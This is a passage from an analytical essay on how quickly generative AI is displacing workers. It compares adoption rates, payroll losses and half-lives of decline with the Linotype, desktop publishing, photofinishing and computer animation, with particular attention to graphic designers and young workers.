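| Time spent working with its help | 6.3% of work hours |
| Time saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% of work hours |

If weekly users work as many hours as everyone else, they use AI in about one of every six working hours. That share has barely changed since 2024, so most of the growth in AI-assisted hours came from new users. Across all workers, AI saves an average of about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. In Barnett's terms, this is potential displacement of roughly 2% of workers, before counting any growth in demand. These figures exclude freelancers' clients who write their own copy with AI, unless they do it as part of a job.

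Adoption is much further along in some occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combines four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026. In those surveys, 80% of public relations specialists and 79% of market research and marketing specialists used generative AI at work. More than half of the workers in these occupations were therefore using it within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release, which is less time than most printing offices took to adopt the Linotype.

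But even there, people use it for only part of the job. Bick and colleagues asked workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupation, and found that at most 70% of the people who do any given task use AI for it. For designing websites or web applications, 55% did. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Adoption may deepen, since people who learn to use AI for one task tend to start using it for others.

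Generative AI has reached workers faster than the Linotype reached printing offices, but employers may take about as long to adopt it as they took to adopt the Linotype. Most jobs still depend little on it.

### How soon the losses came

Freelance writers and illustrators lost work within 6 to 10 months of the first good AI tools, sooner than workers in any earlier wave. Much of that gap comes from differences in record-keeping. Freelance sites log every job post, while nobody kept a monthly count of work for compositors in the 1890s. Substitute compositors at New York's newspapers, like today's freelancers, had no guaranteed work. If anyone had tracked their shifts weekly, losses might have appeared within months of the typesetting machines' arrival.

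Comparing payroll jobs is fairer. The number of graphic designers working for American employers fell in the year to May 2025, two to three years after image generators reached the public. Photofinishing firms began losing jobs quickly about four years after digital cameras became popular, and Disney began its large cuts about six years after *Toy Story*. Generative AI looks somewhat faster by this measure, but only if it caused the fall in designers' jobs, which nobody has shown.

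Another way to time the waves alike is to stop each record after about four years, which is all the time generative AI has had:

| Wave | Clock starts | What the records showed about four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Linotype | Improved model, 1890 | Widespread unemployment in a depression; New York offices had lost 36% of their printers' jobs by 1895 |
| Desktop publishing | PageMaker, 1985 | No usable count; the fastest fall came after 2010 |
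| Digital photography | Cameras taking off, 1997 | Photofinishing jobs down 13% |
| Computer animation | *Toy Story*, 1995 | Disney's animation staff near its peak, up almost half |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | Employed graphic designers down 7% between May 2023 and May 2025, the latest count |

Someone forecasting from these early records would have been wrong about most of the trades. Compositors' jobs soon recovered, Disney's animators lost theirs, and photofinishing collapsed. Designers' jobs have fallen 7%, which puts generative AI in the middle of the group, but the table gives no reason to expect them to follow any one of these paths over the others.

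Resettlement is the interval with the least evidence, and nobody yet knows whether workers displaced by AI will recover faster or more slowly than those in earlier waves.

### Was software faster than the Linotype?

Desktop publishing did not displace workers faster than the 19th-century Linotype, even though software costs almost nothing to copy. If nearly all of the 36% fall in the New York offices' workforce came after the improved Linotype appeared in 1890, that workforce was shrinking fast enough to halve in under eight years. Prepress jobs took nine and a half years to halve. The New York figure covers only offices that had installed the machine, so the trade as a whole shrank more slowly, but the comparison gives no evidence that software was quicker. Machinery also displaced bottle blowers and telephone operators quickly, without software.

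Photofinishing did collapse faster than any of the printing trades. This had more to do with who had to adopt the software than with the software itself. Photo labs lost their business when customers bought digital cameras, whether or not the labs installed anything. A printing firm had to buy equipment and retrain or replace its staff before it could cut prepress jobs.

Adoption of the software also had to wait for other equipment and, in some cases, for customers to change their skills or habits. Desktop publishing needed affordable laser printers to get started. Later it needed printing plants to install equipment that made plates directly from files, and customers who could prepare those files properly. Digital photography needed cheap cameras and a convenient way to view and share pictures, which phones eventually provided, and people had to stop ordering prints out of habit. Disney's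 coloring system needed scanners and film recorders.

Most of this equipment was already in place when generative AI arrived, so anyone with a phone or a computer could use ChatGPT on the day it came out. That gives it an advantage over earlier software where a customer can decide alone to stop hiring, but a much smaller one inside companies that have to reorganize first.

### How fast occupations have changed since 1880

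If AI affects many trades at once, the mix of jobs in the whole economy should change faster than it used to. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) measure how fast the mix changes in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*. They sorted American jobs into 20 broad groups and added up the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, counting rises and falls alike. They call the total churn. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of jobs and business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which together contribute 3.1 percentage points.

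Churn was highest from 1940 to 1970, when people were leaving farms and railroads and office work was growing. The 1990s and the years from 2010 to 2019 had some of the lowest churn since 1880. Desktop publishing was destroying prepress jobs in those years, and photofinishing was disappearing, but both trades were too small to affect total churn. Graphic design is also so small that if every designer on an American payroll moved to a different group of occupations, churn would rise by only about a quarter of a point.

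Deming and colleagues found that churn was higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s. Generative AI can't be the reason, because ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022. The pandemic and the loss of retail jobs are more likely causes. Part of the increase may come from measuring over 12 years instead of 10, which gives employment shares more time to change. Their finding that 1880 to 1900 was more disruptive than any decade of the computer age has the same weakness, because the 1890 data are missing and the two decades count as one period.

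Their figures also allow a comparison of half-lives. These use shares of all jobs, not numbers of workers:

| Group of jobs | Fall in share of US employment | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, 1880–1980 | 20% to 25% per decade | 24 to 31 years |
| Secretaries, typists and similar office jobs, 1990–2024 | 5.8% to 2.2% | 24 years |
| Retail sales, 2013–2023 | 7.5% to 5.7% | 25 years |

Broad groups of jobs have taken about a generation to halve, while jobs in prepress and photofinishing halved in 4 to 10 years. A broad group contains many trades that decline at different times, and some that don't decline at all. If AI displaced half of entry-level white-collar jobs in five years, as Amodei has warned it could, that broad group would shrink about five times as fast as farming did.

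### Young workers and jobs that employers never filled

Payroll data show no widespread displacement so far, but young workers in exposed occupations are falling behind. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI and by 6% overall.

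But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers in the exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

The decline comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. People spend only four years in this age group, so a cut in hiring shrinks it quickly, while the same cut could take decades to shrink a whole occupation. Even so, the decline is slower than in the trades that collapsed. An 11% fall over 43 months corresponds to a half-life of 21 years. The growing gap with less exposed young workers corresponds to a half-life of about 12 years, which is still longer than prepress took to halve.

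Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that different occupations require, and some of the difference in trends began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In a separate summary, they add that their estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis.

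There is also good evidence against some other explanations. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains among non-technology firms. It is largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help with them. I think this evidence makes AI a likely contributor, but it doesn't show how much of the 19% AI explains.

Other studies of young Americans have had conflicting results. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. The result held when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI had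 employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower at the start of their careers, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries.

Both findings could be right. If the most exposed majors account for a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point drop in their employment lowers employment among all graduates by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. A design graduate who works in a café also counts as employed. The evidence is weaker still outside the United States. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%.

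The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two research and policy groups. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

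The report lists AI as one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The gap of 1.5 million also depends on the trend line. If growth would have slowed anyway, leaving 32.9 million jobs instead of 33.4 million, the gap would be 1 million.

The actual fall is smaller than either figure. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. At that rate of decline, white-collar employment would take more than a century to halve.

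### If graphic design shrank like prepress or photofinishing

Graphic design, which official surveys count fairly accurately, is a better place to look for an early collapse. Employers had 212,720 graphic designers around May 2023, 214,260 in May 2024 and 197,830 in May 2025. The table shows what would happen if their number fell at the speed of the two earlier trades:

| Rate of decline | Jobs gone after five years | Designers in May 2025 if the decline began in May 2023 | Designers in May 2025 if it began in May 2024 |
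|---|---|---|---|
| Prepress (half-life 9.5 years) | About 65,000 (31%) | 183,800 | 199,200 |
| Photofinishing firms (half-life 4.3 years) | About 118,000 (55%) | 154,100 | 182,400 |
| Actual count | Not yet known | 197,830 | 197,830 |

If either decline had begun in May 2023, the official survey would have found at least 14,000 fewer graphic designers than it did, a gap far larger than its sampling error. Graphic design employment therefore did not start shrinking at either rate in the first months after ChatGPT's release.

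If the decline began a year later, the count closely matches the prepress path. Graphic design's 7.7% fall in that one year implies a half-life of 8.7 years, but a single year can't establish a trend. Photofinishing lost 9% of its jobs in 2001, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, not much more than graphic design's loss, and by 2005 it had lost 55% of the jobs it had in 2000. But it had also lost 5% of its jobs in 1992, and employment then stayed roughly level for six years.

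The count for May 2026 should help show whether designers' jobs are still falling, and how fast. It would be about 184,000 if they kept falling as fast as prepress jobs did, and about 168,000 if they fell as fast as photofinishing jobs did. If it is still close to 198,000, the drop in 2025 was probably a one-time cut or a change in job titles. None of these figures include self-employed designers, who may be losing income much sooner.

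### Biases in the comparison

The table includes typesetting, photography and animation because technology changed them so much. It leaves out trades where automation failed or took so long that nobody noticed. Bessen's census comparison and Edin and colleagues' Swedish data suggest that declines as steep as those in the three included trades are rare. Choosing dramatic cases makes past automation look faster than it usually was, and generative AI slower by comparison. The AI row has the same problem. Researchers studied writing, translation and illustration first because they expected losses there.

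The short record of generative AI creates a different bias. Researchers have only four years of data, so they can only have found effects that appeared within four years. Slower effects, like the fall in prepress jobs 25 years after PageMaker, can't appear yet. This makes AI's effects look fast, but also small, because most of the losses may still be ahead.

Generative AI is also changing while its effects are being measured. The models in use in late 2026 are much better than those available during the first freelance studies or the May 2025 count of designers. The Linotype also improved after employers started buying it, but a newspaper in 1895 was still using essentially the same kind of machine it had bought in 1890. Each new AI model that can do tasks the last one couldn't may mean that the timing has to start again for the people who do those tasks.
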